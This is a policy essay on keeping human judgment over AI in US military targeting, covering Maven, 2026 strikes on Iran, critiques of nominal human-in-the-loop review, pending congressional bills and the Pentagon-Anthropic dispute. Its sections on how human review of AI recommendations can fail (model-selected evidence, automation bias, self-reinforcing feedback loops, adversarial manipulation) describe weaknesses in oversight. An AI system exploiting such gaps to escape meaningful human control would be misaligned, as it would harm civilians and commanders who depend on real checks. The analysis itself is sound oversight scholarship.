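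Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The corps was a partner in the project and provided data and access. The study was meant to explain how the Pentagon managed to build Maven, and Probasco considered details of a working military system unsuitable for publication. The study therefore does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell.

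The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the 2022 cell was in an exercise. Satellites, networks and weapons had also improved over those two decades, so AI was not the only reason fewer people were needed. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell and leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software, whereas Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but in the study they cite, by Probasco, the hundredfold difference is in the number of people.

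The comparison is still impressive evidence that software can remove a lot of clerical work from targeting. It is weaker evidence about generative AI, because the version of Maven that Probasco described relied on computer vision and workflow tools. It also does not support dropping human checks, since the chain of command still approved each strike request.

The gains could in principle leave more time for those checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a similar system for assigning aircraft to missions, which now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software might draft the schedule in minutes, and they allow a few hours for people to review and revise it. Army leaders want to choose or dismiss a thousand artillery targets in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds.

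Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. Stanley claimed in one passage of his statement to Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different stages of the process, but he did not say which. He concluded that the question was no longer "whether it works". These figures show that the military struck many targets quickly, but Stanley did not report how many of the strikes were mistakes.

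### What officials say people still decide

Central Command has given the clearest public assurance. In a statement it posted on 11 March 2026, Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as well as on what not to shoot and when to shoot. He also said AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

In May, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check". Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines "can't be held accountable" and that there will always be a human in the loop when American forces deliver violence. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasts his remarks with those of Hegseth, who said in January that he would reject any model "that won't allow you to fight wars".

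Hegseth was attacking limits set by suppliers, whereas Bradley was describing the confidence a commander needs before using force. Bradley told the same conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended. Helen Toner, who leads the research centre that published the Maven study, told AP that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is with new technology, because commanders also want to avoid hitting the wrong target. The two men still differed in emphasis, as Bradley wanted to keep existing trials and standards, while Hegseth had given a board the power to waive some of them.

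A revision of the military's targeting doctrine may change what a "final decision" means. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni, the Pentagon approved the revision in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on it on 25 June 2026. As the post describes it, instead of having to approve every engagement in advance, commanders would supervise AI-generated recommendations, watch for civilians and be able to veto a strike, sometimes within seconds. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine, so its exact wording and conditions are unknown.

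If the account is right, the doctrine would allow a human on the loop, who can veto a strike, although Bradley promised a human in the loop, who must approve it. Officials could still say that a person makes the final decision, since choosing not to use a veto is a decision of a kind. But a strike could go ahead without anyone's approval because a commander was distracted for ten seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may come to drive human decisions instead of supporting them.

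### Is a model like a staff officer?

Supporters of fast adoption can point out that commanders already act on work they have not checked. A general relies on staff to count ammunition and read intercepted messages, and military law still holds the general responsible. If this is acceptable with human staff, it is not obvious why a commander should need to check everything a well-tested model produces.

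A commander can ask a staff officer how she reached a conclusion. If the commander asks how she knows that a bridge will hold tanks, she can say that she read Monday's report but has not seen Wednesday's. A model can also generate an answer, but it does so in the same way as it generated the original claim, and the explanation may not describe how it arrived at that claim. Links to sources help because the commander can open them, but this still requires a person to check the output.

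Supporters of this view reply that it is enough for the people around a model to fear punishment, even though a commander cannot discipline the model as he could a captain, a difference central to the official view. The military can relieve a commander who used the model badly, and the government can stop using the company that supplied it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, which include a requirement that systems be reliable and robust.

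This reply works better for commanders than for suppliers. One false sentence about a bridge is not a repeated pattern of conduct, and agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for a company they need. The memorandum also seems to have been written to address a different offence. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations that connects the memorandum's rule against suppliers disabling or altering systems with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute was about limits on use, not faulty outputs. A supplier that has had to accept "any lawful use" can also argue that the Pentagon should answer for the uses because it insisted on choosing them.

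Testing gives the analogy its best support. Evaluators can have a model write ten thousand practice summaries and measure how often it overlooks a later report, which nobody could do with a captain before her first day. A commander with those results might know more about the model's weaknesses than about the captain's. But the results apply to the version the evaluators tested, and Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days of its release. A commander who had learned when to trust the old model would have to learn this again for the new one.

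## Third view: a human check is often nominal, so some uses should be barred

Both official approaches, checking every output and relying on tests and commanders, depend on someone being able to tell when a model is wrong and prevent the consequences. Critics doubt that this is usually possible. They argue that a person can approve an output without any real chance of correcting it, and that the approval makes the tool look safer than it is. Some want armed forces to keep AI out of certain decisions. Others would allow it once its deployers have proved that the checks work.

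### The hearing of September 2026

Critics made this case on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

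The last of these, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. The Ukrainian example shows that decisions became faster, but it does not by itself show that they became worse.

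Defense News, which published Oliverio's story, similarly wrote that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice (translated in Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ*, 2026).

### Four conditions of a real check

These arguments imply that a check is real only if the reviewer has independent information, the competence to interpret it, enough time and the authority to refuse.

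Suppose a headquarters asks a model whether the enemy is storing rockets in a warehouse. The model searches 6,000 documents, including intercepted messages, drone logs, informants' reports and social media posts. It answers that rockets are very probably there and cites twelve of the documents. A captain has twenty minutes to decide whether to propose the warehouse as a target.

The captain opens all twelve documents, and each supports the answer. But nine repeat one informant's claim, and the set omits a message about a clinic moving into the building. Because the model selected the evidence, reading it mainly shows whether the model summarised it faithfully. Recent drone footage would be an independent check. A House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*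 (2026).

Reading all 6,000 documents at a minute each would take 100 hours. In twenty minutes the captain can read twenty, with little idea which documents matter. A reviewer who already knows what to look for needs far less time, since searching the files for "clinic" would take seconds, but the captain has no particular reason to think of clinics.

Even if the captain finds the message, it may be in a dialect the captain can't read. The captain would then depend on a translation, perhaps by the same model, and couldn't tell whether the word means a working clinic or one that closed years ago.

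Finally, the captain may have doubts but no practical way to act on them. The software might let the captain add a note to a target but not remove it from the list. Or rejecting a target might require a written justification to a superior who expects fifty targets by morning, while approving one takes a single click.

Failing any one of these conditions can make the check worthless. Even when all four are met, the captain may miss the error because of automation bias.

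The American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows why reviewers need independent information. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. The association also says the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but considers it unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Whether a person or an AI proposed the target, a reviewer who consulted only the same maps would have had no reason to reject it.

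### Khlaaf on thousands of data points

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has led safety audits of AI systems. She argues that "'human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation". When a model draws on thousands of data points, she says, a person cannot sift through them all to check its conclusion.

This is true of retracing the model's work, but a reviewer can sometimes check the conclusion another way. If a drone showed patients entering the warehouse, the captain would not need to read any of the 6,000 documents. Khlaaf's argument is strongest where no such outside check exists. One of her examples is sentiment analysis, in which software estimates people's attitudes from what they write. If a model reports that a town has turned hostile, a photograph can't confirm or refute it. Khlaaf calls the result of such analysis highly subjective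 and says that even people would struggle to assess it from media alone.

Khlaaf also described language models as "highly inaccurate" in safety-critical work that needs precision. This separate claim depends on the model and the task. A better model would make fewer mistakes about the warehouse, but those that remained would be just as hard for the captain to detect.

Her more recent work concerns systems that pass results to one another. It includes AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), a visual guide made with a group that records civilian casualties. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Khlaaf described the kill chain as different kinds of algorithm linked together, each with its own flaws. In a hypothetical chain of four systems, each right 95 percent of the time and with independent errors, all four would be right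 only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). A person who checked the result at each stage could improve on that figure, but a person who saw only the final recommendation would have to find an error from any of the four systems.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, raises the related problem of hallucinated citations. The captain could count the model's twelve sources without opening them and miss that some do not exist. The journal also warns that many systems are opaque, which makes it hard for operators to notice when the output has become unreliable.

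### Loops that feed on their own outputs

A reviewer can also be misled by evidence that looks independent but came from the system's earlier work. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano, who both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describe how this could happen.

In their account, an AI system starts as an analytic tool that gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person clearly makes the decision. As the system does more of the filtering and ranking, the person chooses among options it has already narrowed. With still more autonomy, people influence decisions mainly by designing and authorising the system, and it becomes harder to say who decided what. Reports of what each action achieved also come back through the same data systems that informed it.

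In the warehouse example, the military strikes the building, and reports of rockets there stop because the informant has fled the bombing. The system records a success and ranks similar warehouses higher. When the captain reviews the next warehouse and checks how earlier recommendations turned out, the record is reassuring, but it is based on the system's own inference. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may come to judge effectiveness by "model coherence, versus ground truth", meaning by how well the outputs fit together instead of by what is happening on the ground. Errors could then compound with each round.

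Annett and Giordano recommend continuous validation against real conditions, and they recognise that this takes up some of the time the tool saves. A force under pressure to adopt AI quickly and fight quickly will be tempted to skip the validation. Annett and Giordano do not propose to bar any use. They want people to define and keep their own part in the process as systems become more autonomous.

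Their essay gives a plausible warning but little evidence for it. They call the effects on human thinking "measurable" but give no measurements, and they cite no case in which such a loop caused a bad decision. They also misstate the scope of Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not normally apply to a chatbot's summary of the 6,000 documents, but they state that it mandates human involvement whenever the military uses AI in operations.

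### Green on how oversight can legitimise a bad tool

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that a weak human check can do more harm than good. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that, on the available evidence, people cannot do the oversight expected of them. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial tools seem acceptable without fixing their problems.

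Suppose officials hesitate to buy a tool because it makes mistakes, but they buy it after the supplier says a person will review every output. The reviewer can't correct the mistakes, and the tool causes the harm the officials feared. The supplier and the agency can then both blame the reviewer, who becomes what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone".

Green's argument holds only if the review rule made the purchase easier. That is hard to prove without knowing what officials would have done if there had been no rule. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil for its speed and would probably have launched it without the reminder to double-check. The argument fits targeting better, because military leaders regularly answer public concern about AI targeting by promising that a person will decide.

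Green wrote about government algorithms in general, and his article predates ChatGPT, but some of the conditions he describes are also common in armed forces. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. But an officer may have more training than a civilian caseworker and more to lose from a mistake. West Point cadets judged an algorithm's advice better than the public did, which is modest evidence that reviewers differ.

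One can accept much of Green's diagnosis and still try to repair review. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* agrees that having a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". It treats AI users' ability to exercise appropriate judgment as a central issue, which suggests better training and staffing as remedies. The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source is another attempted repair, meant to give reviewers independent information. Green's position leaves room for such repairs, but he would require agencies to show evidence that they work before relying on them.

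### A ban, or a burden of proof

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which a group of organisations and individuals signed in June, makes the broadest demand. It calls on companies and states to stop providing AI systems for the military kill chain. This would cover image recognition as well as language models, and would apply even where a reviewer met all four conditions. The signatories also object to the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks, so better review alone would not satisfy them.

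Khlaaf's argument about volume would support a narrower ban on using generative models for tasks where nobody can check the answer by other means, such as judging from someone's messages whether they are hostile. Even this ban could be hard to enforce, because Maven now handles both logistics and targeting, and an analyst could ask an office chatbot to summarise the same messages.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* makes similar demands for military systems, including legal and ethical review before deployment, verified reliability and strict limits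 on where and when forces may use them.

The Pentagon could test captains' review of the warehouse tool's output by planting errors in practice cases, giving captains the usual twenty minutes and counting the errors they catch. This would be hard to do properly within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models. Public review would be even harder to arrange, because the Pentagon has not even released its revised targeting doctrine. Congressional committees could examine the results in secret, though this would fall short of what Green proposed.

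### Replies to the critics

Some defenders think the critics misdescribe what happens. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in the Iran war and that AI had not removed people from the loop. This answers a cruder criticism than Mysyshyn's, since she accepted that a person makes the final decision and asked whether that person could have decided otherwise.

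A more direct reply is that an imperfect check is better than none. If a model makes 5 errors in every 100 recommendations and reviewers catch 2, 3 get through instead of 5. Under Green's argument, however, the checked tool should be compared with no tool. If staff working by hand would make 4 errors in 100, the checked tool still has the lower error rate. But if it lets them process 500 recommendations in the time they once needed for 100, 15 errors get through instead of 4. Defenders can answer that 475 of the 500 recommendations were correct and may have saved soldiers' lives. Experiments could replace these invented figures with real ones, but they could not establish how many correct strikes would justify a mistaken strike on a clinic.

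A ban would also forgo benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that AI systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training, but grants that the case for autonomy in military systems is serious, partly because AI can process far more information than any human team. That ability could protect civilians. For example, software that compared old target maps with recent images might have identified the school in Minab.

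*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase does not prove that AI was responsible, because the number of strikes or the rules for them could also have changed. Early Maven also relied on image recognition, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

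Researchers can also measure how often reviewers catch errors, how long a proper check takes and whether errors build up when a system learns from its own results. Other parts of the dispute are about values. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing the expected harm to civilians among the decisions militaries are bringing AI into, and no accuracy test can establish how much harm is acceptable. The burden of proof is also partly a question of values, because until someone has tested the warehouse tool, a commander must either use it or do without it, and a mistake would harm different people in each case.

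## Fourth view: human judgment should be required by statute and contract

Supporters of the fourth view share much of the critics' diagnosis but do not want a broad ban. They want Congress to require human judgment by law, and some also want AI companies to require it in their contracts, so that a defense secretary cannot remove the requirement alone. A captain who has twenty minutes to judge a warehouse cannot insist on more time if the Pentagon can waive the only rule that grants it. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls for "robust guardrails" in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it must pass, which makes it a good vehicle for AI rules, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA*.

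### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most of the proposals build on an existing rule about weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

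Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads "human judgment" in the directive as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require anyone to steer a weapon or approve each shot. An officer might study an area and decide to launch, after which the weapon could operate autonomously. The officer may therefore have finished exercising judgment before the weapon finds a target.

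The directive is stricter about design and approval. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or intended targets restarts the process. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

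None of this applies to systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive could cover a missile fired at the warehouse, but not the model that processed 6,000 documents and recommended the warehouse as a target. If the recommendation was wrong, the missile could perform exactly as it did in testing and still destroy a clinic. The omission is easier to understand given that the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release.

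### The revision due in September 2026

The revision that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or what it changed. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, officials must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so those committees may learn of a revision before the public does.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Host countries might respond, he wrote, by closing bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could then have a reason to cause such an accident deliberately, by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly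 fire that resulted from the recommendations of decision-support software, most of which the 2023 text does not cover.

Congress has so far used statute mainly to monitor how the Pentagon applies the directive. The Pentagon must report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 NDAA also requires it to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver, the system concerned and the expected duration. These duties make waivers visible, but a defence secretary could remove the need for waivers by loosening the directive enough.

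### What Congress proposed in 2026

In May, a House subcommittee drafted a section for the next NDAA that would extend the Pentagon's policy beyond weapons to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force (House Armed Services Committee, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

The Senate's committee approved its own bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The framework also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's amendment to the defence bill was meant to keep people in authority over lethal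 force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). He also won amendments to the annual intelligence bill, listed in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

The most detailed of these proposals is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 8 June.

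| Proposal | Who must do what | What counts as human judgment | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee draft | The defense secretary must update policy within a year, for weapons and for AI used in planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks | The secretary decides, but must set "realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervention and override | Audit rules that the secretary writes, and reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 |
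| Senate committee framework, with Kelly's phrase | The Pentagon must ensure that personnel exercise judgment, and its operational test office must check that systems work as expected | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", backed by means to supervise, intervene and take manual control | Records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses |
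| Kelly's intelligence amendments | The director of national intelligence must review AI in targeting, and AI outputs must carry a visible mark | No definition, but the mark should prompt further validation where appropriate | The review itself, and reports to Congress on newly considered uses |
| HALO Act | The secretary must ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | That commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Records of data, decision logic and human actions, detailed enough for review afterwards, and a repository of incidents |

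### Which software the clauses would reach

The House draft goes furthest beyond weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planners once asked software how to destroy something, but now also ask it what to attack and with which weapons. The usual process brings together many planners with different expertise, who act as checks on one another. Clark worried that AI might consider the same factors without anyone being able to see how it had weighed them.

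The word "intended" could considerably narrow the range of systems the draft covers. Maven is clearly intended to support decisions about force. A general chatbot on GenAI.mil may not be, even if an analyst uses it to summarise forty reports for an attack across a river. The Pentagon could close this gap by basing its policy on how a system is used as well as on the product itself. The draft allows this, because it requires the secretary to sort systems by mission context and the consequences of an error.

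The HALO Act's design rules cover weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to an operator. A lawyer could argue that this definition covers parts of Maven, though another could object that Maven is not a weapon. Even if the definition applied, semi-autonomous systems that cannot act autonomously would not need the bill's senior review, but they would still be subject to its rules on records, interfaces and testing.

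Schiff's list of prohibited uses is broader and applies to any AI the Pentagon uses, including AI for logistics and intelligence analysis. For example, it would forbid using AI to infer an individual's emotional state. That might rule out some of the sentiment analysis that Heidy Khlaaf considers impossible to check.

### What would change for the reviewer

The Senate framework makes the directive's phrase somewhat more specific by requiring that a system let people supervise it, give them enough data to monitor it, and allow them to stop it or take manual control. These requirements are useful for a drone but less useful for a captain reading a recommendation. The captain can already stop the software by closing the window, but still does not know that it left out the message about the clinic.

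Schiff's bill comes closer to meeting the four conditions of a real check, which are independent information, competence, time and the authority to refuse. It would require interfaces and training that make commanders and operators analyse the output, and systems that give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind that output. Testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge a recommendation. The word "may" would let the Pentagon skip the test that would show whether the captain's twenty minutes are enough. Replacing it with "shall" would make time and authority legal requirements.

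None of the four proposals in the table clearly guarantees independent information. The House bill of July would do so by requiring a non-AI source, but that requirement would achieve little if the only other source were a report written partly with the same model. The bill would therefore need to define "non-AI source" strictly.

Kelly's marking rule would help people further from the tool. A visible mark that survived each step would give the commander in the bridge example a reason to ask who had checked the claim about tanks. But the mark could easily disappear when a planner copied the information by hand. And if a staff used models for nearly every document, the mark would do little to show which ones needed attention.

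The HALO Act defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. The bill would hold that officer accountable regardless of how much AI contributed, which would prevent senior officers from blaming the software or a captain. But the officer could be a general who never saw the AI's recommendation. One general might be accountable for a whole class of engagements, which could have meant hundreds of targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. The bill also requires that officer to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". With hundreds of targets in a day, either the general would have to slow the strikes or the requirement would become a formality.

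### How anyone would find a breach

Accountability would depend mostly on records. If the warehouse system kept its target selection data, an investigator could establish that the message about the clinic was among the 6,000 documents but not among the twelve the model cited. "Decision logic" would be harder to record for a language model, because its explanations of its own answers are unreliable. The record would still show what the captain saw and how long the captain had it open.

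The Senate's repository would include near misses. If the captain happened to find the message and rejected the target, but had no duty to report it, other units might never learn that the tool had missed a clinic, and the next captain might not catch a similar error. The House draft has a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would apply from development and purchase through to operation and would not be limited to weapons.

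Someone also has to read the records. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to verify that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The House section on policy contains no penalty. Congress would learn from the required reports which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, but members would have to use hearings or funding to force a change.

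### Nuclear weapons and tracking inside the United States

The bills would forbid AI outright for a few uses. The Senate committee's text would bar it from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", an idea that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) would go further and ban AI in nuclear targeting. The committee did not adopt that ban, so its text would allow AI to help choose the targets presented to a president, who would still have to make the decision to launch.

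Schiff's bill also covers the steps before the decision. It would forbid removing a person from the chain of decision-making for actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions, including the use of nuclear weapons. That could cover an analyst who checks whether a missile warning is real. The bill would not specify how many people must check the warning or how much time they must have, and in a nuclear alert they might have only minutes.

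Schiff would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to track or predict the location of people in the United States unless a court order or other legal authority allowed it. He would also prohibit profiling people solely for exercising rights such as free speech. The Senate committee's protections against surveillance are less specific.

### The final bill, and the law already in force

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate committee's leaders released the text the two chambers had negotiated (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the intelligence bill as one of its nine divisions, so Kelly's amendments could become law as part of it. The defence part also has sections on a repository of test facilities, regional test hubs and the leadership of the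 operational test office.

Those sections could improve testing, but they do not define human judgment. Negotiators may have altered or dropped any of the clauses in the table when they wrote the final text. As of 8 December, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

An earlier law, the 2026 NDAA, requires some scrutiny of the tools themselves. The Pentagon must develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, including their performance and their compliance with its ethical principles. It must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028, but the law sets no minimum level of performance. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, a threshold that GenAI.mil and Maven passed long ago.

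The timetable is slow compared with the pace of adoption. GenAI.mil will have been open for more than two years by the final deadline, and new models are supposed to arrive so quickly that an assessment could describe one that staff no longer use. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress make up for this with regular briefings and letters, which would help only if members kept asking.

### The dispute with Anthropic

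A company can set limits faster than Congress because it can refuse to sell. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required "any lawful use", which was incompatible with both restrictions.

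The argument became public in February. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without any human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in either way, but that a supplier could not dictate which lawful operations the military carried out. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm's products out of defence work.

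Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. Neither early ruling decided who was right.

The dispute was narrower than one over human review in general. Anthropic had accepted the use of Claude in intelligence work and military planning, and its restriction on weapons applied only when no person was in the loop. A captain who approved the warehouse after a hurried look at twelve documents would have broken neither of the company's two limits.

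### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and published some of the wording. The published terms bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under those authorities. The contract therefore takes its standard of human control from the government's rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so a contract that relies on it does not require this either.

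This also makes the missing revision important to the contract, because OpenAI's limit would protect very little if the Pentagon could loosen the contract by loosening the directive. OpenAI said that the agreement refers to the rules in force at signing and that later changes would not weaken it. The company also planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. These arrangements give it some chance of noticing a forbidden use, which a written promise alone would not.

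Google's terms are less certain because they come from press reports in April 2026. According to those reports, its classified agreement states that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If so, it states what both sides intend but gives Google little power to enforce it.

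Contract terms are hard for any supplier to enforce. Suppliers usually suspend service to a customer who breaks the terms, but NSPM-11 directs agencies not to let them do that without approval. A company that suspected a breach could complain, go to court or decline to renew. It might have trouble proving the breach, because the evidence would be classified and the people who knew about it would work for the customer.

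### Objections to legal limits

Many of the key terms are vague. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree in July 2026 on what "autonomous weapons" means. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has been policy since 2012 without a clear definition, and a statute that only repeated the phrase would give an officer no more guidance than the directive does. Supporters' better reply is to point to the Senate's list of required features and Schiff's rules on records, since an inspector can check whether a log exists without first defining judgment. They can also answer that laws often use open terms such as "reasonable care", which courts define case by case, though this argument is weaker here because courts seldom examine military strikes.

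More precise rules can become outdated. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also expected Congress to find it hard to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improved. For example, a law requiring a person to check every coordinate by hand might remain in force after software had become much better at the task. Congress could amend such a rule in the next year's NDAA, but the military might need the change sooner during a war.

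The House draft is meant to avoid this by leaving the details to the defense secretary. It calls for rapid fielding after changes to a model and does not require current operations to stop while officials write the policy. But Hegseth, who listed test and evaluation among his "blockers", would decide what testing is "appropriate". Schiff dealt with a similar risk by tying his bill to the Pentagon's ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so that a secretary could not weaken the duties in the law by revising the principles.

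A legal duty also does not guarantee that officials will act on it. The 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April. The committee's tasks include planning safeguards for human decision-making. By the end of June, no public material showed whether the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce its creation. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

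### Should companies set the limits?

Some object to contractual limits partly on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Limits that differ between suppliers could also confuse staff. An analyst might be allowed to do a task with one model on GenAI.mil but not with another, because of rules that no commander chose.

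Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons can be defended as a statement about its product's limits. An aircraft maker that publishes a maximum load is not making defence policy, and an air force that exceeds that load cannot fairly blame the maker for the crash. Amodei similarly claimed that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have tested that claim. The restriction on surveillance depends more on a view about how a government should treat its citizens, so the complaint about private policymaking is stronger there, although a company is generally free to decline work it considers wrong.

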